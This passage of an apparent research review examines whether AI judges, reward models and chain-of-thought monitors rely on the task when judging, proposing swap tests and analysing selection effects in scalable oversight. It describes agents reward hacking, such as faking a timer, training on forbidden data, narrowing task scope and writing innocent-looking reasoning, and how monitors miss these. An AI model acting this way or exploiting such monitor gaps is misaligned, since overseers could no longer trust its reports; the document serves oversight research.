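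Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, changed the appearance of programs without changing what they do. For each of five languages, they took 200 programming-contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem. They removed all comments from the solutions, then added a comment, renamed the variables or inserted an unused function. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on the Python programs.

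| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 43.2 |
| Comment that the author is an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 45.4 |
| Comment that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 50.6 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.0 |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 42.7 |
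| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 44.9 |

The comments mostly changed how lenient GPT-4o was towards all programs, and had little effect on its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The change in leniency matters most if only one program has a comment calling it correct, or if the judge has to approve each program separately. The comments affected Llama 3.1 70B much more. The words "correct code" raised its acceptance of correct Python programs from 49.0% to 83.3%, and of incorrect ones from 16.5% to 41.9%.

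The comments describing a different task come closest to a swap test. They had the largest effect on GPT-4o, lowering its acceptance of correct Java programs by 26.7 points. But the requirement in the prompt stayed the same, and the false comment conflicted with both the requirement and the code. A judge might reject the program after comparing the comment with the requirement, or after comparing it only with the code. The drop therefore can't show whether GPT-4o used the requirement.

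Rewriting the code without changing its behavior can also change a verdict. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. For each function, they made one version with an injected bug and another that behaved exactly like the original but had, for example, a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop. Both judges rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java versions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these rejections may be noise, because the functions were selected after a single acceptance, perhaps by luck.

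AI judges can also overlook errors that stop code from running. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B had the problem and a reference solution when it judged answers. It accepted 83.35% of one model's answers that passed Python's syntax check, but also 60.56% of those that failed it. Nearly all the failures involved a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket. Such code can't run, so it can't meet the requirement, even if its logic is right. Qwen2.5-72B is an old model, and stronger ones may accept fewer such answers.

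### Does more context help?

A judge may reject a program because its prompt leaves out code from elsewhere in the project. Crupi and colleagues gave their judges only the description, the function's signature and the function. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted 72% of the Java functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. For Python, the figures were 46% and 35%. The findings didn't change when the researchers repeated the analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that need no outside code, so they concluded that missing context was not a major cause of the errors.

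This comparison selects functions that need less context, so it doesn't show what would happen if judges received more. In the same study, the researchers attributed 37% of a sample of mistaken approvals to wrong behaviour that the judges missed, 32% to missing context and 27% to ambiguous requirements.

Studies that did add context also found little benefit. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight frontier models on 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. None found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged, and the models did worse with structured information about the surrounding code than with the changes alone. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), automatically retrieved code was often irrelevant, and reviewers that used it were reliable only at catching problems visible in the change itself, such as spelling and style errors.

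But surrounding code is reference material, and adding it doesn't test whether a reviewer uses the requirement. Human reviewers also flag issues that no requirement covers, so a model can miss many of their comments and still have checked the code against the requirement.

### Judging specifications

A formal specification states a requirement as precise logical conditions, and software can then prove that a program meets them. If the specification misstates the requirement, a program can be proved to meet the specification and still be wrong. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 581 programming-contest problems into specifications. They checked each specification by running it on test cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs.

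GPT-5.3-Codex also judged the specifications it had written. For each one, it received the problem statement, a few of the contest's tests and the specification. Of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed the evaluator, it accepted 49 (25.7%). Of the 336 that passed, it rejected 26 (7.7%).

The judge missed about a quarter of the faulty specifications, but it probably relied heavily on the problem statement. Many faulty specifications are internally consistent and wrong only because they don't match the problem. For example, one problem asked contestants to divide a range of whole numbers into pairs with no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the numbers in a pair were not both even, so it allowed 3 and 6. The contest's official tests contain valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can expose a specification that is too strict, but a specification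 that is too loose accepts them all. The judge would usually have to compare the specification with the problem statement to notice a missing condition.

That is an inference, because the researchers didn't remove or replace the statement. The trained verifier that Singh and colleagues tested on formal translations fell almost to chance when it was given the wrong problem, which makes the inference more plausible. GPT-5.3-Codex was also judging its own work, so it may have repeated some of the misunderstandings that caused the errors.

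### The missing swap test

No published study appears to have tested a code judge on the same code with the requirement deleted or swapped. The evidence that these judges use the requirement but apply it unreliably is therefore indirect.

The closest deletion test is in *R2E-Gym* (2025), where a trained verifier chose the best of 26 patches. When the verifier saw only the final patches, without the record of how the agent had produced them, the success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The test removed part of the agent's output but kept the requirement. *R2E-Gym* trained a new verifier for each type of input, so the drop measures how useful the record is, not how much an existing verifier depends on it.

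*Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that changes the code and keeps the description the same, which is the reverse of the missing experiment. *METAMON* (2025) shows a model the same documentation with two opposite claims about what a program does, so a consistent judge has to give opposite verdicts. A swap test for code could use the same idea.

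It would need pairs of requirements, x₁ and x₂, that differ by a word or a clause, and two programs, y₁ and y₂, that each satisfy only one of them. In the example at the start of this section, one program would return the first position and the other the last. The judge would see all four combinations. If r is its score, or 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the quantity to measure is

I = [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂)] − [r(x₂, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)].

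Any part of the score that depends only on the requirement or only on the program cancels out. A judge that ignores the requirement gets 0, and one that gives the right verdict all four times gets 2.

The programs should be similar in length and style, with no comments and with neutral function names, because a name like `last_position` would reveal the requirement. The experimenter should run both programs on both sets of tests and discard any pair that the tests can't distinguish. Reworded requirements and repeated prompts would be controls, as in other swap tests. Prompting the judge without any requirement would show which program it prefers by default.

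*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) includes benchmark descriptions from which a model removed exactly one requirement. These provide only half of each pair, because a program that meets the full description usually meets the shortened one too. To complete each pair, the experimenter would have to replace the missing requirement with a conflicting one.

The experiment should also check whether the judge can follow the code. After each verdict, the experimenter could ask the judge, in a separate prompt, what the program returns for an input where the two requirements call for different outputs. If a judge correctly answers that `position` returns 1 for [5, 8, 8] and x = 8, but accepts the function when the requirement asks for the last position, misreading the code can't explain the error.

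## What does this mean for chain-of-thought monitoring and scalable oversight?

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor reads the intermediate steps, or chain of thought, that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended investing in the method alongside existing safety measures, but warned that it may be fragile. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI already uses the method on its frontier models and internal agents. One target of this monitoring is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended work.

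### What a monitor looks for

OpenAI describes monitoring as a way to notice when an agent's behaviour may be unsafe or inconsistent with the user's goals. A monitor can often spot unsafe behaviour from the agent's text alone. For example, if an agent writes that it will sabotage a decryption and make the error look accidental, a monitor can flag this without knowing what the user asked for.

Other actions are violations only because of what the task asks for or forbids. In one case, the instructions told an agent to train a model without using hand-written responses. The agent wrote its own list of sample answers, including one about the capital of France, and trained the model on it. Without the prohibition, the same code would be ordinary work. Similarly, hard-coding the expected test answers is cheating if the user wanted a general function, but correct if the user wanted a lookup table.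 Doing unrequested work and quietly solving an easier problem are also violations of this kind. These are the only violations an overseer might miss because it neglected the task.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the dependence explicit. Let X be the task, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property the monitor looks for. If g(Y | X, O) is the true probability of the property, the best possible monitor of the reasoning reports

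m(Y | X, Z) = average of g(Y | X, o) over the outputs o that the agent might produce after reasoning Z.

When a violation shows in the output alone, g does not depend on X. Real monitors can mispredict the output from the reasoning, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap, or misjudge whether an output has the property, which they call the elicitation error. Neglecting the task is an elicitation error, so a monitor that predicts every output correctly could still make it.

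However, an agent's reasoning can reveal a violation that a monitor could otherwise detect only by checking the agent's actions against the task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, includes the reasoning of an agent that considered tampering with the clock used to time its code and called this "arguably cheating". A monitor could flag that remark without checking it against the task.

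*Terminal Wrench* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 detects hacks when such remarks are removed. It caught 82% of hacks at a 5% false-alarm rate when it saw the full reasoning, 62% after a rewrite removed explicit mentions of hacking but kept the technical actions, and 44% when all of the agent's commentary was removed. The rewrite reduced detection most for the hacks that look most like legitimate work, such as simplifying the algorithm. These drops are consistent with monitors relying partly on confessions, though the commentary may also have helped GPT-5.4 follow the code.

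### How well monitors detect task-relative violations

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset to check its monitors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents, run on 21 models, working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, and 103 show unprompted reward hacking, in which an agent bypassed or ignored the task's constraints. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and caught 87% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference, perhaps because a hack usually has to appear in the code.

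METR's monitors read long transcripts in chunks, and each chunk repeats the first five messages so that the monitor has the task as context. The monitors' high scores don't prove that they used this context, because the main comparison was between hacks and entirely benign runs, which a monitor might separate by how odd the code looks. Monitors can also miss hacks for reasons other than neglecting the task. One agent replaced the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and added a comment about shrinking the time the scorer measures. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

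*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating the monitor's comparison of the agent's actions with the task. An agent had to reconcile four required orders with delivery records. It chose which orders were in scope and saw a score equal to the share of those orders it had marked complete. It could raise the score by removing a required order from the scope. Removing one of the two irrelevant orders would have been harmless, so a monitor had to check the task's list to tell whether a removal was legitimate. An honest agent that made mistakes could end up with the same gap between its score and its real progress.

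The 60 runs included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of the exploits and wrongly flagged 1 failure. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same input caught 4 exploits and flagged no failures. With a different prompt, the Llama model caught 13 but also flagged 20 failures. A simple program with two rules caught all 14 and flagged 1 failure, which suggests that developers don't need a model to check task constraints they can write as code.

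In an exploit that no prompt named, scripted agents added orders that the task didn't require and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. Gemini flagged none of the first 5 runs and none of 25 later ones, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. Yet in 16 of its 20 judgements on the first 5 runs, it accurately described the extra work, for example as orders outside the required scope. Gemini had compared the work with the task but then failed to apply the criterion. Llama flagged all 25 later runs, but its explanations described actions that had not occurred, so its success is no better evidence of understanding.

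METR found something similar in an early test in which agents did unrequested side jobs. Monitors that were told the main task usually detected the unrelated work, but didn't always treat it as suspicious enough to flag.

The results in *BenchShield* (2026) are much worse. A model received the task description, the transcript and the recorded outcome, and had to say whether the agent had hacked the reward. Its accuracy was 36.4%. Under a majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. *BenchShield* concludes that transcripts don't contain enough information. But those two error rates add up to 127.5%, and guessing would give about 100%, so something in the transcripts may have misled the model. Kezendirane cites Advani's work on agents that falsely claim success, in which judges relied on confident closing language and the number of actions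 instead of the verified state of the system.

### Nobody has swapped a monitor's task

No published study appears to have shown a monitor the same transcript with a different task. Guan and colleagues run nearly the reverse of this swap test. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a stated property of an agent's actions. To measure it, they multiply the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags by the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. In one type of test, they run the agent with and without an addition to its prompt, such as a hint that a professor favours answer D, and the monitor must decide whether the hint influenced the agent. They always tell the monitor that the agent received the hint, even when it didn't. The task description therefore stays the same while the agent's reasoning changes.

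Other tests in the suite use coding tasks that nobody should be able to complete honestly, such as one with an impossible time limit. If the agent's code passes the task's tests, the researchers conclude that the agent cheated. This gives a clear label for a task-relative violation, provided the limit really is impossible to meet. But each transcript is always shown with the correct task, so a high score can't show how much the monitor used the task description.

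The missing experiment would take few resources. An experimenter could show a monitor the transcript of the agent that trained on its own hand-written answers, once with the original instructions and once without the prohibition. A monitor that used the instructions to judge the agent would flag only the first version. The experimenter would have to remove any passage where the agent repeats the rule, and choose hacks that don't look suspicious for other reasons.

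### Monitors that have the answer

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested a different swap in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They kept the question and the reasoning fixed and changed the reference answer. They collected 237 solutions by frontier models to 79 very hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight monitors had to say whether each solution contained an error and where the first one was.

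Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which monitors flagged 30 points more often. The share of flawed solutions with right answers that they flagged changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.888, higher than the average monitor, but would have missed every flawed solution with a right answer.

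The researchers then took solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer was known to be correct. Flagging was 66 points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference had correctly identified the first wrong step. The same monitor passed the solution as error-free in 98 of those cases when given the false reference, and in only 2 when given the true one.

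Unlike these monitors, the judges that Lee and colleagues tested often overruled a false reference on questions they could answer themselves. The physics questions were much harder, so the monitors probably had weaker beliefs to weigh against the reference. It is also partly reasonable to defer to an answer described as correct, but of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer.

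The experiment shows that monitors can let an acceptable conclusion override a fault they are able to find, and a reward hack also reaches an acceptable result by an unacceptable route. The evidence about right answers with flawed reasoning is limited, because the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of the 24 solutions. The experiment also doesn't measure whether monitors neglect the task, since every monitor had the question throughout.

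### When selection makes a rare failure common

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot check on their own, often with the help of other AI systems. A model might criticise another model's output, two models might debate in front of a judge, or several judges might vote. Developers then use the verdicts to choose outputs or train models. Choosing among many outputs can magnify a rare failure.

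Suppose that 2% of a model's outputs are polished answers to an easier task than the one set, and that the judge always wrongly prefers them. Best-of-N then selects such an answer whenever the N outputs include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ᴺ, or about 8% for N = 4 and 73% for N = 64. It rises because each extra output is another chance to include such an answer, even though the model itself is no worse.

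The result depends heavily on how the judge treats these off-task answers, as the table shows.

| How the judge treats off-task answers | Selected, N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers them | 2% | 8% | 73% |
| Ranks 90% of them last and prefers the rest | 2% | 0.8% | 12% |
| Scores them one standard deviation higher on average | 2% | 4% | 13% |
| Scores them like any other output | 2% | 2% | 2% |
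| Always ranks them last | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

(The calculation for an advantage of one standard deviation assumes that both kinds of output have normally distributed scores with the same spread.)

A judge that ignores the task causes harm through selection only if off-task answers also look better than the rest. They may well look better when the real task is hard, because it is easier to write a clean solution to a simpler problem. This is a serious concern for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard tasks. Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems show that off-task answers can outnumber correct ones among the outputs a verifier accepts, though the results don't measure selection pressure.

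The calculation also assumes that each output has the same independent 2% chance of being off-task. If the model instead always substitutes an easier problem on 2% of tasks and never does so on the others, 2% of the selected outputs will be off-task for any N, and even a perfect judge cannot lower that share by choosing among the outputs.

Real judges probably aren't fully blind to the task either, as the losses with wrong questions in mathematics suggest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that one reward model penalized answers to a slightly broader or narrower task by about one standard deviation, which would cancel an equal advantage in polish. But partial detection may not be enough when N is large. A judge that catches 90% of off-task answers does better than a random choice at N = 4 but worse at N = 64. To match a random choice, it has to catch all but about one in N of them, or 98.4%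 at N = 64.

### Panels, critique and debate

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of off-task answers independently, a majority vote misses about 10%. If they all miss the same answers, the majority vote still misses 20%, and their agreement makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

The physics experiment suggests that monitors from different developers can share a weakness. All seven flagged fewer of the flawed solutions when the false reference matched the wrong answer, and more of the sound solutions when it conflicted with the right one. The first effect ranged from 20 to 82 points, so monitors on a panel would differ in how strongly the reference affected them, but not in which direction. *BenchShield* took a majority vote over repeated trials of a single model, which can average out random variation but not an error that the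 model makes every time.

Critique may even favour an off-task answer, because an honest attempt at a hard task usually has flaws a critic can find, while a polished answer to an easier task may have none. The main problem with the off-task answer is that it answers another question, and a critic can find that only by comparing the answer with the task. Critiques can also be specific and wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues paired sound solutions with a false reference, the monitors located the supposed error in an intermediate step in 83% of the newly flagged cases. A judge might find such a critique more convincing than a bare complaint about the final answer.

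Debate gives an opponent a reason to point out that an output answers the wrong question. A judge can often check that objection without being able to solve the problem, so debate could help judges that can detect a mismatch but give it too little weight, as GPT-4 apparently did on LLMBar. But if the judge ignores the objection, training debaters on its verdicts would teach them to stop raising it. And if both debaters misread the task in the same way, neither would raise it.

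These predictions are based on how the methods work. Yeadon and colleagues used a debate between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to help label their solutions. The debate and the physicists agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of the cases that both had labelled. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, against 15% by chance. These results give some evidence of how well debate can locate errors in physics, but the study didn't compare debate with a single judge or test it on answers to the wrong question.

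### Training against a judge

Repeatedly training a model on the outputs a judge chooses compounds the effect of selection. Suppose that in each round a developer trains a model on outputs chosen by best-of-4, and the trained model reproduces them in the same proportions. If the judge always prefers off-task answers, their share rises from 2% to 8%, 28% and then 73% over three rounds. This is the same effect as one round of best-of-64, since 4³ = 64. Real training would not reproduce the selected outputs so exactly, but a developer who never uses a large N can still end up with strong selection.

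Training also changes what the monitor has to detect, a feedback loop that *hacktrace* (2026) describes. Anwar and colleagues deliberately produced such a loop by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a scoring flaw that gave full marks to any negative answer. A monitor checked the reasoning for signs of hacking, and its verdict counted towards the reward. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw.

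Their remedy adds a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the output. For task x, reasoning z and output o, it is based on

log π(o | z, x) − log[average of π(o | zₖ, x) over K samples of reasoning],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. The value is high when the output is more likely after its own reasoning than after other reasoning about the same task. This reduced both the hacking and the misleading reasoning. It doesn't make the monitor compare the output with the task, though, so it can help with a neglected task only by making the reasoning reveal the substitution. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought for a related reason, to keep them informative and legible.

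### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

One might reply that these worries apply mainly to weak judges. A strong reasoning model can restate the task, list its requirements and check the output against them, so it should rarely prefer a polished answer to the wrong question.

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this, including Claude Opus 5.5's high score on LLMBar. In the physics study, the monitors without a reference all had the same question and solution, but their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite separated exploits from honest failures better than the smaller Llama model did. Guan and colleagues found that letting a weak monitor reason for longer improved monitorability.

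But a false reference still misled stronger monitors. When the reference matched the wrong answer, Fable 5's flag rate on flawed solutions fell from 83% to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84% to 27%. Both then flagged flawed solutions less often than the weakest monitors did with no reference. In Kezendirane's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accurately described the out-of-scope work and still let it pass, so restating the task would not have been enough.

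Even a stronger monitor may also find little evidence in the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares two monitors at the end of training with flawed rewards. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6-luna raised average monitorability only from 0.04 to 0.13 on one measure and from 0.05 to 0.17 on another. A perfect monitor would score 1. Such low scores could mean that the reasoning no longer revealed the hack, in which case both monitors could have scored poorly without neglecting the task.

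None of these studies isolates the effect of restating the task, because the stronger models differ from the weaker ones in many other ways. By the selection argument, best-of-64 would need a 98.4% detection rate, well above Opus's 91% accuracy on LLMBar, although ordinary off-task answers may be easier to notice than those in LLMBar. To settle the question for a particular judge, researchers would have to measure how often it prefers off-task answers as N grows, using outputs that a model produced naturally on tasks that are hard for that model.

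## Can overseers be made to depend on the task?

Developers can push an overseer to use the task by changing its training data, its training signal, or the procedure it follows when judging. Remedies of all three kinds have raised scores on ordinary benchmarks, but few researchers have run a swap test afterwards. It is therefore usually unclear whether the improved overseer reads the task more closely or has only lost a bias, such as favouring long outputs. The same doubt applies to two remedies from earlier sections, interaction distillation and selecting training pairs by prompt-free gap. It applies less to renaming the classes "safe" and "unsafe", because Alloula and colleagues tested that remedy by changing the policy itself.

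### Borrowing outputs from other tasks

In ordinary preference data, every output appears with the task it was written for. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also show each task with the preferred and rejected outputs of two other tasks, chosen at random.

Suppose the task is "What is 15% of 80?" and people preferred the answer "12" to the answer "14". The borrowed outputs are two poems about autumn and two explanations of how to remove a wine stain. Six outputs make 15 pairs:

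- In one pair, the original, "12" beats "14".
- In eight pairs, one of the task's own outputs meets a borrowed one and wins, so even "14" beats the better poem.
- In six pairs, both outputs are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

A reward model that ignores the task can't learn anything from the eight new comparisons. Across the whole dataset, each output wins four such comparisons under its own task and loses four under other tasks. If scores depend only on the output, the reward gaps in these comparisons must average zero, so the average Bradley–Terry loss can't fall below 0.693, the loss from guessing.

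Most of the new pairs are easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

A model can still satisfy every label without reading the task closely. It could check whether each output is on topic, rank the on-topic ones by style, and give the rest the same low score. The method therefore teaches a model to notice when an output doesn't match the task, but only the original pair provides information about which of two genuine attempts is better.

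On RewardBench, the method raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward model chose the best of 64 outputs, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The ties contributed little. A chat model trained with the full method had a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 51.7% without the ties.

Other papers, including *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), have also found the method useful. Two teams reran it as a baseline for their own remedies: Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, and Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. All the models in the table are versions of Gemma 2 9B, and each cell shows accuracy first without and then with the borrowed outputs.

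| Experiment | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 80.6 → 84.2 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, model compares two outputs | 81.2 → 82.5 | 63.6 → 71.1 | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley–Terry model | 79.1 → 83.5 | 58.9 → 69.2 | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, Bradley–Terry model | 83.2 → 85.9 | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |

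Of the three categories, only Chat-Hard improved in all four experiments. That improvement could come largely from a weaker length bias rather than greater dependence on the task. Chat-Hard consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, and always choosing the shorter output gets most of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right. The method also reduces reward models' preference for longer outputs. In the best-of-64 experiment, the average chosen output shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770.

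Safety fell in two of the experiments, perhaps because some of the new labels are wrong. If two tasks are both harmful requests, a refusal written for one is also a good reply to the other, but the method would still label it worse than an answer that complied.

Srivastava and colleagues' own method, Crome, instead places two answers under a borrowed, unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally, as a good overseer should in a random swap test. It also has a language model improve or damage one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and trains the reward model to prefer the better version. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8% for the model that compares two outputs.

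None of these figures comes from a swap test. Liu and colleagues did test for one irrelevant preference by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred outputs in training. The model trained with borrowed outputs favored that phrase less afterwards, but it could learn to ignore a stock phrase without reading the task.

### Using a decoder as a training signal

Lu and colleagues start from the idea that a good answer should reveal what the user wanted. They trained a decoder on 20,000 tasks with four answers each. It receives u, a sparse list of features that describes an answer, and predicts x, the vector that represents the task inside Llama 3 8B. Its error is

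s(x, u) = ‖Lu + b − x‖²,

where training sets the matrix L and the vector b. The four answers differ in length and tone but respond to the same request, so the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common.

The error then enters the reward model's loss. If Δr is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their errors, the loss is

−log σ(Δr + k(s⁺ − s⁻)),

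where k sets the strength of the signal. Suppose the preferred output reveals the task better, so that k(s⁺ − s⁻) is −1. A reward gap of 4 then counts as only 3, and the loss is 0.049 instead of 0.018. Training therefore pushes the gap wider. If the preferred output reveals the task less well, a smaller gap is enough.

With this signal, the 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% it reached with borrowed outputs. Borrowed outputs worked better for a 2-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy from 72.5% to 75.5%, compared with 74.5% for the decoder.

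The decoder is good at ignoring style. Its error was lower on a preferred answer than on a longer or more flattering rewrite of that answer 87.7% of the time. But its error was lower on the preferred answer than on the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues see this second result as evidence that the signal adds something human labels don't contain. It also means the decoder's error doesn't separate good attempts at the task from bad ones.

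The closest they came to a swap test was changing the outputs instead of the task. A language model wrote two longer versions of each answer, one that kept to the question and one that drifted slightly from it. The standard reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, and the new one did so 64.2% of the time. This is better evidence than a benchmark average, because both versions were long. But an answer that drifts may also look less coherent by itself, so a model could detect some of the drift without reading the task.

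### Scoring backwards

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) builds the same idea into the scoring. In its method, FLIP, a language model sees only the output and infers the instruction most likely to have produced it. The score is the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one.

For example, the real instruction might be "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the guess "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". Without articles, the instruction has six words and the guess has nine, and they share four. Precision is 4/9 and recall is 4/6, so the score, their harmonic mean (F1), is 0.53. The output lost points because it gave an overview instead of a list of three.

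The score from an overseer of this kind must depend on the task. The model guesses the instruction without access to the task, so fluent writing raises the score only if it helps to identify the instruction. But a fault doesn't lower the score if the instruction is still recognisable. The wrong answer "15% of 80 is 14" identifies the question as well as the correct answer, 12, and would get the same score.

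Some factual errors do lower the score. If an answer names the panda as the animal that symbolises the United States, the model may guess that the question was about China. The error is detectable because it makes the answer fit a different question, which an arithmetic slip usually doesn't do.

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the best of four outputs and guessing is right 25% of the time. They compared FLIP with three ways of directly asking the same models for a verdict. The table shows average accuracy, and each row uses the best of the three direct methods.

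| Category | Direct verdict | FLIP | Direct verdict, valid replies only | FLIP, valid replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% | 40.8% | 61.3% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| Precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% | 29.5% | 29.0% |
| Mathematics | 21.2% | 27.2% | 37.6% | 39.8% |

The paper reports that FLIP improves on the baselines by an average of 79.6%, but those baselines often scored below chance because ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors. Among valid replies, FLIP shows a large gain only in the Focus category, which follows LLMBar's design. In the other three categories, it scores within about two points of a direct verdict.

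FLIP's advantage over ordinary judging also shrinks in stronger models. On Focus, GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% as an ordinary judge. Trained reward models do better than FLIP when available. A Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 79.5% on Focus and 71.6% on mathematics, while FLIP with a general model of the same size scored 65.7% and 26.3%. The Skywork scores used a slightly more lenient scoring rule. FLIP is therefore most useful for catching off-topic answers when a developer has only a small general model and no preference data.

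These tests vary the outputs for a fixed task, as LLMBar does. FLIP would easily pass a test that swaps in a random instruction, since a different instruction nearly always lowers the word overlap. Swapping in a very similar instruction would be more informative, because a changed number or a missing "not" may alter only one word.

### Checklists and second readings

Changing the judging procedure requires no new preference data if the judge is already capable. One method turns the task into a list of yes-or-no questions before the judge reads the output. The judge then has to answer a question about each requirement, so it can't overlook one because the output is well written.

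Checklists seem to help weaker judges most, since a checklist greatly improved Clef's results on LLMBar but not those of the strongest judges of its type. A judge with a checklist can still check a requirement incorrectly, as the missed violations in *IF-RewardBench* show. And if the model that writes the checklist overlooks a requirement, the judge gets no question about it.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to judge in two passes. In the first, it chooses a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or instruction adherence, and notes possible problems in each output. In the second, it rereads the outputs with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. Reinforcement learning penalises wrong verdicts and, more heavily, replies in the wrong format.

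The 14-billion-parameter version of this model, Branch-and-Rethink, averaged 84.2% on three preference benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison, which has 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.7%. Removing the second pass lowered the score by up to 3.7 points on one benchmark, and running it without the notes from the first pass lowered the score by up to 2.8. Adding a third or fourth pass also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model began to flag errors that weren't there.

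The method is meant to focus the judge on likely faults, and its second pass concentrates on the outputs. The model chose an average of 2.5 criteria per comparison on one benchmark. If instruction adherence isn't one of the chosen criteria, nothing directs the second pass back to the task. The reported results come from ordinary benchmarks, so we don't know whether two passes make the verdict depend more on the task than one pass does.

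The extra reasoning is slow. The 14-billion-parameter model took 15.9 seconds per comparison on two H100 chips, while a 70-billion-parameter reward model that returns only a number took 0.25 seconds. The difference matters in best-of-N selection and training, where an overseer may have to score millions of outputs.

### What swap tests of remedies have found

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested remedies by swapping an instruction for one that looks similar but needs a different answer. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the other asks for those in additive models. A reward model should score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" higher with the first instruction than with the second.

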